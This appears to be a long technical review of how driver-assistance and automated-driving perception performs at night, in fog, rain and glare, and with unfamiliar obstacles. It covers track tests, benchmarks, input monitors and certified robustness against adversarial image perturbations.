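Emergency braking that detects pedestrians reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27 percent, according to research cited in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). The same research found no benefit on unlit roads at night. Reflective clothing helps human drivers notice pedestrians, so Kidd and Spivey, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, tested whether it also helps these systems.

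Kidd and Spivey drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. They tested with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. The mannequin wore black, white, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs. They ran up to three trials in each of 26 conditions, and ran fewer when a car responded consistently, for a total of 167. The table gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the mannequin, where 100 percent means the car stopped in time.

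| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, 20 lux, low beams | Slowed | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53 to 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all trials but one |

The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84 percent of its trials, the CX-5 in 88 percent and the Forester in 2 percent. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so the CR-V, the CX-5 or both had radar.

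Reflective strips at the joints help people recognise a walking figure because they trace the movement of the limbs. The CR-V and CX-5 did not slow for a mannequin wearing these strips at any level of street lighting, although both slowed in some conditions for the same mannequin in plain black. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered separate bright segments instead of a human form, which would be a misreading. The strips may instead have upset the camera's exposure, so that the rest of the body disappeared into the dark, which would be closer to a lost signal. Measuring a car's speed cannot distinguish between the two.

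Test organisations use standardised mannequins so that results are comparable, but Kidd and Spivey also warn that manufacturers may tune their software to recognise them. A car could then score well in official tests and still miss a person whose clothes break up the outline of the body.

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent material, not on black. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (AAA, 2025) tested this combination, using a shirt and trousers that meet the highest US visibility class for workwear. Each of four cars approached a mannequin crossing its path at 25 mph, by day and at night with low beams and no street lighting. Each car made five runs per condition, and the driver's only response was to release the accelerator after a warning. The table shows how many of the five runs ended without a collision.

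| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. The totals were similar, but individual cars differed. The Malibu did better with high-visibility clothes, while the Accord responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothes and gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs with high-visibility clothes. Five runs per condition are weak evidence for a single car, because if clothing had no effect, all three of the Accord's responses would still fall in the ordinary-clothes group about one time in 12. The Accord's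 result is more convincing alongside that of the CR-V, another Honda, which never slowed for reflective clothing in the earlier test.

The Model 3 missed the mannequin by only 4 to 10 centimetres in the four daytime runs it passed when the mannequin wore high-visibility clothing. When the mannequin wore ordinary clothes in daylight, the car warned the driver but never applied emergency braking. In three of these five runs, it slowed just enough to avoid a collision when the driver released the accelerator, because an electric car's motor then acts as a brake. In the other two, it hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h.

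The same report shows how quickly such results go out of date. When AAA ran the night test in 2019 with earlier versions of the same four models, none of the cars braked or gave a warning in any of 16 runs. That result was fair for those cars, but a 2025 Camry performs much better than it would suggest.

### Flashing emergency lights

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) examined whether the flashing lights might have contributed. They fitted emergency lights to ordinary cars and filmed the cars with cameras from seven commercial systems. Two were Level 2 systems, one in a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and one from an unnamed manufacturer. The other five were off-the-shelf cameras that warn drivers of hazards such as drifting out of their lane.

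The team then ran the footage through four open-source object detectors. For each frame, a detector gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 that a car is present, and a driving system typically ignores objects that score below a set threshold. In the Tesla footage, the scores stayed above 0.9 while the emergency lights were off. Once the lights were on, the scores fluctuated, and those from three of the detectors sometimes dropped below 0.4. In one frame, a detector gave the car a score of 0.03.

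The timing is good evidence that the lights caused these swings. Light-sensor measurements showed that one set of lights flashed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. Glare from the flashes changed the car's colours in the image, so the detectors' input kept changing.

How much flashing lights impair detection depends on the lights and the surroundings. Feldman and colleagues tested 14 flashing patterns, seven with blue lights and seven with red and blue. One detector barely lost the car when the lights were blue, but gave it a confidence score below 0.4 in 20 percent of frames when they were red and blue. The team also filmed a car from five metres away as evening fell. The same detector's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest light and 0.59 in the dark. A score of 0.59 would count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

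Three open-source trackers did not make up for the lost detections in this experiment. Tracking software links detections over time, so in principle it could keep following a car that the detector briefly misses. The team's remedy combines a filter that removes the glare with a second detector trained on images of emergency lights. It raised the average confidence of two detectors by 0.20 and was fast enough for live video.

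The study tested open-source detectors on footage from a Tesla camera, and no car drove itself. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to Tesla's software and that their findings may not explain the actual crashes. Tesla may have trained its detectors on far more images of emergency vehicles than the open-source ones were trained on. The study therefore makes it plausible that flashing lights contributed to the crashes, especially at night, but does not show that they caused any of them. NHTSA told the team it was aware that some driver assistance systems had not responded appropriately to emergency lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its programme for reporting security flaws, although emergency lights are common on the road.

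### Staged hazards in China

In July 2025, the Chinese car-media company Dongchedi published a test of Level 2 systems in 36 production cars. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), Dongchedi closed a real highway for several days, partly because some systems work fully only on public roads. Other cars drove alongside the test cars, which limited their room to swerve.

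There were six highway scenarios:

- A vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car.
- Roadworks block the lane at short notice.
- At night, roadworks force a merge beside a truck that juts into the open lane.
- At night, an unlit car stands across two lanes, as if after a crash.
- A car joins from a ramp and cuts aggressively across the lanes.
- A dummy boar runs across the road.

In Dongchedi's highway tests, 36 cars passed 44 of 183 runs, or 24 percent, according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). In nine urban scenarios, 26 of the cars passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44 percent. No car passed every scenario. There were 139 failures on the highway, fewer than the "216 crashes" in Electrek's headline, which is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios. Some cars skipped scenarios because of damage or because Dongchedi had narrowed the field.

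*Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that 47 percent of cars avoided the hazard in the night-time roadworks scenario with the truck. That is a poor result for a system that drivers may trust at highway speed, but it is about twice the average for the highway scenarios. The effect of darkness can't be determined from this result because Dongchedi did not repeat the scenario in daylight. AAA ran its scene both by day and at night, and Kidd and Spivey varied the lighting at night, so their tests provide better evidence of how lighting affects performance.

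A pass or fail result also depends on both what the car perceived and how it responded. Many cars tried to swerve before braking, even with another vehicle beside them, and the test driver often remarked that the cars had been following too closely. A Xiaomi SU7 signalled emergency braking, briefly stopped slowing, then braked again and crashed. A Tesla Model 3 recognised the boar but did not slow down enough. These cars seem to have responded wrongly, whereas a Leapmotor C10 that drove into the back of a truck at night, despite having lidar, may have misread the scene.

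Critics said that speeds and following distances varied between models, and some alleged that people had interfered with the cars or blocked their sensors. Others called the scenarios too extreme. Dongchedi replied that it had standardised the conditions and that the results applied only to the scenarios tested. The objection that the scenarios were too extreme is the weakest, because drivers need the system to handle stopped cars and roadworks. Unequal speeds would be a serious flaw in a ranking, because a faster car has less time to react to the same hazard.

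Each car also attempted each scenario only once. The Aito M9 passed three of the six highway scenarios and the cheaper M8 passed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tesla's result is less likely to be due to chance. The Model 3 and the Model X each passed five, and a car with a 24 percent chance of passing each scenario would pass five or more in only about one of every 260 runs through all six. Both Teslas used only cameras, but none of the tests took place in heavy rain or fog, so the result is little evidence of how Teslas perform in the conditions covered by NHTSA's investigation of the company.

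Widely viewed videos, such as YouTuber Mark Rober's comparison of a Tesla with a lidar-equipped car, are uncontrolled demonstrations. They can show that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

### Fog, glare and the US braking standard

Controlled tests of production cars in fog or sun glare are still scarce. The 2026 experiments by Lee in fog and by Sabry and colleagues in rain, described earlier, used research vehicles. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026), from South-East Asia's car safety programme, sets out how to test driver assistance, including at night and in rain, but contains no results. Rain and darkness are easier to stage than glare, because a test team can spray water or wait for nightfall, while a low sun stays at the same height for only a few minutes.

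The US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, tests cars in darkness but not in glare or bad weather. Besides the rules for stopped vehicles described earlier, it requires cars to avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness, with tests on low and high beams. The brakes must at least activate for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, half the limit for a vehicle. The test conditions exclude rain and fog, and they keep the car from driving towards a low sun. This makes the results repeatable, which matters because a failed test can lead to a recall, but a car could meet the standard and still fail to detect a stopped vehicle in the conditions that preceded the Rimrock crash.

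The September 2029 deadline may also move. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031 and small ones until September 2032. The change, announced in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is not yet final and is open to public comment for 60 days after publication. A legal challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

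NHTSA wants to delay automatic emergency braking in new cars, arguing that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests of 2025 cars, the systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found the delay particularly confusing because the government is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

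The track tests give both sides some support. In AAA's night runs, the Malibu and Accord hit a pedestrian mannequin in ordinary clothes seven times out of ten at only 25 mph, so many cars probably are not ready. But the Camry avoided it every time, and in the insurance institute's test the 2023 Forester failed once in 53 trials. Good night-time braking at city speeds is already possible in ordinary family cars. Neither test went faster than 25 mph, so they don't show whether even the Camry and Forester could meet the standard's requirements at higher speeds.

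## Benchmarks of perception models in bad weather and with unknown objects

A benchmark runs perception software on thousands of stored images or lidar scans in which people have already marked the objects, whereas a track test puts a whole car through a few dozen runs. Researchers can therefore use benchmarks to compare many models in many conditions, although most benchmarks can't show whether a car would have braked in time.

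Some benchmarks add simulated corruptions, such as fog, blur or noise, to clear recordings. Others use recordings made in real bad weather, or scenes with objects that do not appear in the training data.

### How benchmarks measure lost accuracy

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A detection usually counts as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true one closely enough. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision, or AP, summarises this trade-off:

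AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Here P(R) is the precision at recall R. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average over all classes of object, and often over several overlap requirements too. Both scores run from 0 to 100 percent. The relative drop compares a model's scores on clear and corrupted data:

relative drop = (AP_clear − AP_corrupted) ÷ AP_clear

A detector whose score falls from 60 to 45 has lost 15 points, or 25 percent of its original score. False detections and badly placed boxes lower the score too, so this drop does not mean that the detector misses a quarter of the cars. Missing a car straight ahead lowers the score no more than missing one parked across the street.

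### Simulated weather

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known early benchmark of this kind. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including fog, snow, brightness and motion blur, to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. It measures average accuracy over these corruptions, whereas adversarial tests use the worst small change an attacker could make. The error rate on uncorrupted photographs fell from 43.5 percent for the image classifier AlexNet to 23.9 percent for the later ResNet-50, but the extra errors caused by corruptions barely changed.

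*DRIVE-C* (2026) points out that photographs from the web lack the viewpoint, geometry and continuous motion of a vehicle camera. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023) instead applied 27 corruptions to driving data containing both camera images and lidar scans. The resulting benchmarks include KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, named after the datasets they alter.

In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both to test a new detector, RoboDistill. The table compares its mAP on nuScenes-C with that of three detectors from the 2023 study. "Fused" means the detector uses camera and lidar together.

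| Simulated condition | 2023 camera (BEVFormer) | 2023 lidar (CenterPoint) | 2023 fused (BEVFusion) | 2026 camera | 2026 lidar | 2026 fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 53.3 | 65.1 | 70.5 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 64.0 | 68.8 |
| Sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 52.2 | 65.0 | 68.6 |
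| Motion blur | 19.8 | – | 64.7 | 52.2 | – | 68.9 |
| Fast-moving objects | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 57.1 | 58.9 |

In a 2023 benchmark, simulated snow lowered the camera detector's score by 86 percent, while simulated sunlight did not lower it at all. The sunlight result is a reason to distrust the simulation, since real low sun can make part of an image unreadable. Fog caused a larger relative drop for lidar (26 percent) than for the camera (21 percent).

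The fused detector had the highest score in every condition on nuScenes-C, but fusion can also make detection worse. On KITTI-C, fog lowered the best lidar detector's score from 84.4 in clear conditions to 79.5. The score of Focals Conv, a fused detector, fell from 85.9 to 44.6 because the fog corrupted both of its inputs. To benefit from a second sensor, the software must be able to discount whichever sensor has become unreliable.

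The 2026 detector, RoboDistill, had a relative drop of under 4 percent in fog, but Song and colleagues had trained its image encoder on the same types of corruption that they then tested. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged this practice when they released ImageNet-C. On KITTI-C, RoboDistill scored 86.8 in rain with this training and 56.8 without it. Its results therefore show that a detector can learn to cope with the kinds of simulated weather used in its training, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in other weather.

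The detector also covers only 54 metres from the car in each direction. That is about half the stopping distance from 65 miles per hour, so even a perfect score would not show that the detector could find a broken-down car on a highway in time to stop.

### Models that go from images to a path

End-to-end models turn images into a planned path, so researchers score the path instead of bounding boxes. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on nuScenes recordings, with each simulated condition at its most severe level. The table shows three of them. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took over the next three seconds. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something.

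| Simulated condition | UniAD | DiffusionDrive | ST-P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 m; 0.29% | 0.57 m; 0.08% | 3.28 m; 1.61% |
| Fog | 1.03 m; 0.32% | 0.62 m; 0.12% | 5.77 m; 5.38% |
| Snow | 1.18 m; 0.97% | 1.03 m; 0.40% | 7.69 m; 6.58% |
| Brightness | 0.98 m; 0.33% | 0.75 m; 0.20% | 4.06 m; 2.42% |
| Motion blur with position and heading errors | 1.68 m; 1.30% | 1.00 m; 0.26% | 3.94 m; 3.08% |

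Snow hurt all three models' performance more than fog did. A fourth model, CoIRL-AD, had almost the same path error in snow as in clear conditions (0.64 and 0.63 metres), but its collision rate nearly tripled, from 0.18 to 0.53 percent. Most driving is done at a roughly steady speed, so a model can stay close to the recorded path on average and still fail to brake in the few seconds when it needs to.

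In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that writes a short explanation of each path it plans, on 1,996 driving clips. Its average error over 6.4 seconds was 2.00 metres in clear images, 2.09 in simulated dense fog and 2.06 when they made the images 60 percent brighter. Yet dense fog changed the planned path by more than 5 metres in 47 percent of clips.

The 5-metre figure combines the changes at all 64 points along the path, so it corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point. Image noise too slight to affect the average error also moved 19 percent of paths by that much. Light fog moved 18 percent, so it was no more disruptive than the faint noise, but dense fog was clearly more disruptive.

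Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, may cope somewhat better with degraded images. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that driving systems built on these models withstood most simulated sensor corruptions better than systems without language, though still not well enough. The models sometimes produce text that isn't a valid path. The usual scores exclude these cases, which overstates the performance of a model that fails completely, so Liao and colleagues added a penalty for them.

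### Real fog, rain and darkness

ACDC, a widely used set of real driving images, covers fog, rain, snow and night. Researchers often use it to test models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of similar streets. The Seeing Through Fog dataset, also known as DENSE, comes from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), it contains about 12,000 samples from the road and 1,500 from a fog chamber, and visibility in its real fog ranges from 20 to 100 metres.

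Direct sun is rarer in such collections. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) includes it and compares three camera detectors on 750 images from campus, highway, residential and rural roads. YOLOv8 is the kind of fast detector a car could run, while Co-DETR and SAM3 are larger and slower. The table gives their mAP, averaged over the four kinds of road.

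| Real condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |

Darkness was the hardest condition for all three. The other differences are less reliable, because each combination of road and condition had only 30 images, and they showed different scenes. On campus, SAM3 scored 68.9 in fog and 49.6 in good light, surely because of what was in the pictures and not because fog helped.

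Real recordings can also make a detector look too good. Gohari and colleagues labeled only the objects that a person could identify in the image, so failing to detect a car completely hidden by fog would not count as a miss. Simulated fog avoids this problem because the labels come from the original clear image.

The team then used SAM3 to label the rest of its recordings and trained YOLOv8 on them. YOLOv8's average score rose from 34.2 to 50.2, with gains of 33 points in direct sun on residential roads and 29 points in highway fog. A fast detector can evidently learn a lot from recordings of real bad weather. But the test images came from the same recordings as the training images, and the images were only half a second apart, so the improvement on unfamiliar roads would probably be smaller.

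### Does simulated fog predict real fog?

If a model's score in simulated fog predicted its score in real fog, researchers could avoid much expensive data collection. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this with segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. They compared the models' scores on ACDC with those on Cityscapes images altered with ImageNet-C's corruptions. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores on the altered images perfectly predicted those on ACDC.

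| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated corruptions are therefore a reasonable way to find models that are robust in general, but this kind of simulated fog is a poor way to choose a model for fog. It accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation between models in real fog (a correlation of 0.349). Simulated frost was a better predictor, perhaps by chance. The comparison provides no specific evidence about rain, because ImageNet-C has no rain corruption. It also measures only how models perform relative to one another, so even the high correlation for snow does not show that simulated snow lowers scores by the same amount as real snow.

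Part of the reason may be that many simulations ignore distance. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, makes fog by blending patchy noise M into the whole image:

I' = (1 − α)I + α · 255 · M

With α at 0.6, every car keeps 40 percent of its contrast at any distance, whereas in real fog, distant cars lose more contrast than near ones. The same study simulates glare by adding a bright spot at a random place in the image. The spot can saturate pixels, as the sun does, but it may appear on the road surface, and the camera does not adjust its exposure in response.

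Better simulations may narrow the gap between simulated and real weather. The 2023 study behind KITTI-C reports that its simulated weather, which uses more physically based methods, gave results consistent with real data. *SynFog* (2024) found that defogging software worked better on real images after training on its physically detailed fog than after training on two older synthetic datasets. But there is still no widely accepted measure of how realistic simulated fog is, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026). Good scores in simulated fog therefore still need to be confirmed in real fog.

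### Objects outside the training classes

A standard segmentation model must assign every pixel to one of its known classes. If a mattress is lying on the road and "mattress" is not a class, the model has to label it as road, car or something else. Its confidence scores don't necessarily reveal the mistake, because they compare only the known classes with one another and must add up to 100 percent. A detector that draws boxes may draw none around the mattress, because it learns during training to treat everything without a label as background.

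Anomaly segmentation tries to solve this by scoring each pixel by how unusual it looks. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain in *OoDDINO* that a single threshold for the whole image works badly because a low one flags harmless background and a high one misses parts of the object. Their method uses a vision-language detector to find suspicious regions, then sets different thresholds inside and outside them.

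The usual measure is FPR95, the share of normal pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of obstacle pixels. Liu and colleagues reached 0.06 percent on the road obstacle images in the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark and 7.8 percent on its more varied anomaly images. If the road fills a million pixels, a rate of 0.06 percent means 600 false ones, enough for a phantom object about 25 pixels wide and high.

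Results depend heavily on the dataset. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) compares methods on video, where software can check whether an object persists from one frame to the next. When set to detect 95 percent of obstacle pixels, its best method wrongly flagged 3.7 to 6.2 percent of normal pixels on three datasets and 25.6 percent on a fourth (a measure called FPR95). The rate on the fourth is too high for a car to brake at every detection, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a method is ready for the road.

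Unusual objects in bad weather are harder still, and there is little data on them. Early obstacle benchmarks mostly show clear weather in cities, and ComsAmy, which adds bad weather, has only 468 images, according to *ClimaOoD* (2025). *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025), which introduced ComsAmy, found that a leading method got much worse in bad weather. Rain also affects lidar. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset of unknown objects in lidar scans, rainy scenes have visibly fewer returns from the road surface.

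Rare events are difficult to record, so some researchers stage them in a simulator. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses closed-loop tests, in which the model's decisions move the simulated car and change what its sensors detect next. It pairs 100 ordinary routes with 100 altered versions in which, for example, an animal replaces a pedestrian or hay bales block the road. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in success between the two versions shows the effect of the unfamiliar element.

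| Model | Input | Success on ordinary routes | Success on altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| SimLingo | Camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

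PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, even though it did not have to perceive anything. In one blocked-road test, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed. Better detection alone would not correct these wrong responses to unfamiliar scenes. In another test, there was a wall across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road on it. The success rates of the four strongest models all fell from nearly 100 percent to zero, even though lidar would have measured a flat surface.

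Vision-language models do not solve the problem either. SimLingo had the largest drop of any model that used sensors, while Orion had the smallest but did poorly even on ordinary routes. Vision-language technology has helped find strange objects in images, as in *OoDDINO*, but there is less evidence that it helps a car decide how to respond to them.

### Can software recognise its own poor input?

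Degradation detection could make up for some of these weaknesses if it worked reliably. One general approach is to check whether an image resembles the training data. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compare several methods for doing this in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. A large pretrained model turns each training image into a list of numbers that describe its content. The monitor learns which combinations are common and raises an alarm when a new image has an unlikely one. The monitor can respond to both fog and strange objects without being trained on examples of either.

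This approach spotted unfamiliar images better than earlier methods. When Keser and colleagues used it to flag and remove suspicious images, a segmentation model made fewer mistakes on the rest, so the flagged images tended to be ones that caused errors.

FPR95 means something different for these monitors than for obstacles. It is the share of unfamiliar images that a monitor misses when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. The other 5 percent of familiar images cause false alarms, which is far too many for a car that acts on single images. At 10 images a second, the monitor would average 30 false alarms a minute. A practical monitor would have to combine many images before alerting the driver, which would delay the warning.

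A monitor that detects unfamiliar images may miss poor ones. If developers add thousands of foggy images to the training data, fog becomes familiar and the monitor may stop reacting to it, although the cameras still cannot see through it. A car therefore also needs software that directly measures visibility, glare or dirt on the lens. Public false-alarm and miss rates for such software are hard to find, even though NHTSA's investigation of Tesla centres on this function.

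Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose monitoring a model's explanations. When fog or noise added to an image changed the wording of Alpamayo's explanation, the model's planned path changed about five times as much as when the wording stayed the same. However, they found this by comparing each corrupted image with its clear original, which a car driving in fog doesn't have. The monitor would need another reference, such as the explanation from a moment earlier, but the explanation may also change because the scene has changed.

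### Closed loops, recovery and commercial systems

Most of these benchmarks score models on stored recordings, so braking too late doesn't change what happens next. Closed-loop simulation corrects this but can introduce errors of its own. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, the dominant closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end models, and finds that its comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. The test software could also replace a model's steering with a simple turn towards the next point on the route.

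Benchmarks rarely measure how quickly a detector recovers after missing an object. Two detectors could have the same average precision even if one misses a car in every tenth image and the other misses it for three seconds straight. The first may be safe because tracking can fill the gaps, but the second may cause a crash.

Fang and colleagues tested a way to recover lost performance by adjusting a small part of the network during the drive. The adjustments are based on the difference between the car's predicted and actual positions, along with the model's uncertainty in its perception. In simulated fog, the method recovered an average of 58 percent of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23 percent of the increase in collisions. They reset the model at the start of each nuScenes scene, which lasts about 20 seconds, so the test does not show whether the adjustments would stay stable through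 an hour of fog or do harm once it cleared.

These benchmarks do not test the software that Tesla or Waymo uses on the road. The nuScenes training set contains less than four hours of driving, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's fleet has done. Commercial systems have probably learned from far more fog and glare, so their scores may drop much less. Outsiders could not easily check this even if they had the software, because it is designed for data from the company's own sensors in their usual positions on the car, and the public datasets were recorded with different sensors.

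## What certified perception research proves

Benchmarks measure how a model performs on the images researchers chose. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about how the model performs on every image in a stated set, including images nobody has tested. This research first addressed deliberate attacks on image classifiers rather than bad weather, so most of the sets contain images with small changes to their pixel values.

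### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give the wrong output. Small changes can work because a network adds up a huge number of inputs. A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Researchers usually scale these values from 0 to 1, so the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, called one grey level, is 1/255.

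Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value in an image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score for "car". An attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by 5.9 by shifting every value one grey level in the right direction. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.015. Real networks are more complicated, but the same effect helps explain why a model can withstand the random noise in a benchmark and still fail against an attacker.

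Developers can train a network on attacked images, but stronger attacks have broken many defences that seemed to work. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) wanted certificates to end this "repeated game between attackers and defenders". The field's goal was a guarantee that would hold against every attack within a stated set, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

A robustness certificate covers only a specified set of input changes. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. For example, an attacker who puts tape on a road sign may change a few pixels by far more than a certificate allows.

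### What a certificate states

To define the set, researchers need a measure of the distance between the original image x and an altered image x'. They mostly use one of these two:

‖x' − x‖∞ = the largest change to any single value

‖x' − x‖₂ = √(sum of the squared changes to all values)

An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image in which no value has changed by more than ε. In an ℓ2 ball, an attacker has a total budget and can spread it over the whole image or spend it on a few pixels. If F is the classifier and p is either ∞ or 2, the certificate reads:

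for every x' with ‖x' − x‖p ≤ ε, F(x') = F(x)

The set could also describe fog or haze, and some researchers have certified models against such changes, but ℓp balls are much more common.

The formula does not require F(x) to be correct. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, that wrong prediction can still have a valid certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) defines as the share of inputs that a model labels correctly and provably keeps labelling the same way within the radius.

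### Bound propagation

Bound propagation tracks the whole set of allowed images through the network. Each pixel value starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε. The verifier, the software that looks for a proof, then calculates the range of values each number can take, in each layer in turn. If the score of the chosen class stays above all the others throughout the final ranges, the verifier has proved the certificate.

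Most layers calculate weighted sums. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives this rule for the centre μ and half-width r of each interval:

μₖ = Wμₖ₋₁ + b, rₖ = |W|rₖ₋₁

|W| is W with every minus sign removed, because in the worst case all the errors push in the same direction. Between these layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For ReLU, the verifier simply applies the function to both ends of the interval.

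Intervals are quick to calculate but can be much too wide. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which can change by up to 0.1. The first layer calculates a = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b = x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0 and 0.4. ReLU changes neither. The network then calculates m = a − 2b − 0.1 and outputs "car" if m is positive. Combining the lowest a with the highest b gives m = −0.1, so the intervals don't rule out a wrong answer.

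However, a is lowest when x₁ is 0.5, and b is highest when x₁ is 0.7, so they can't take those values together. Linear bounds avoid this mistake by recording how a and b depend on the inputs. Substituting gives m = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.1, which is never below 0.1, so the answer is certainly "car".

Linear bounds are exact here only because neither a nor b can be negative. If b ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, ReLU would put a bend in the function, and the verifier would have to accept looser bounds or treat negative and positive b as separate cases. Splitting the problem like this is called branch and bound. It can eventually settle any verification problem, but 30 such splits could produce about a billion combinations. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

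De Palma's experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 2/255. A network trained on attacked images correctly classified 88.2 percent of clean images and 73.3 percent of images under a standard set of attacks. But with up to ten minutes per image, the verifier could certify only 1.2 percent of the first 500. For most of the others, it could neither find an attack nor prove that none existed.

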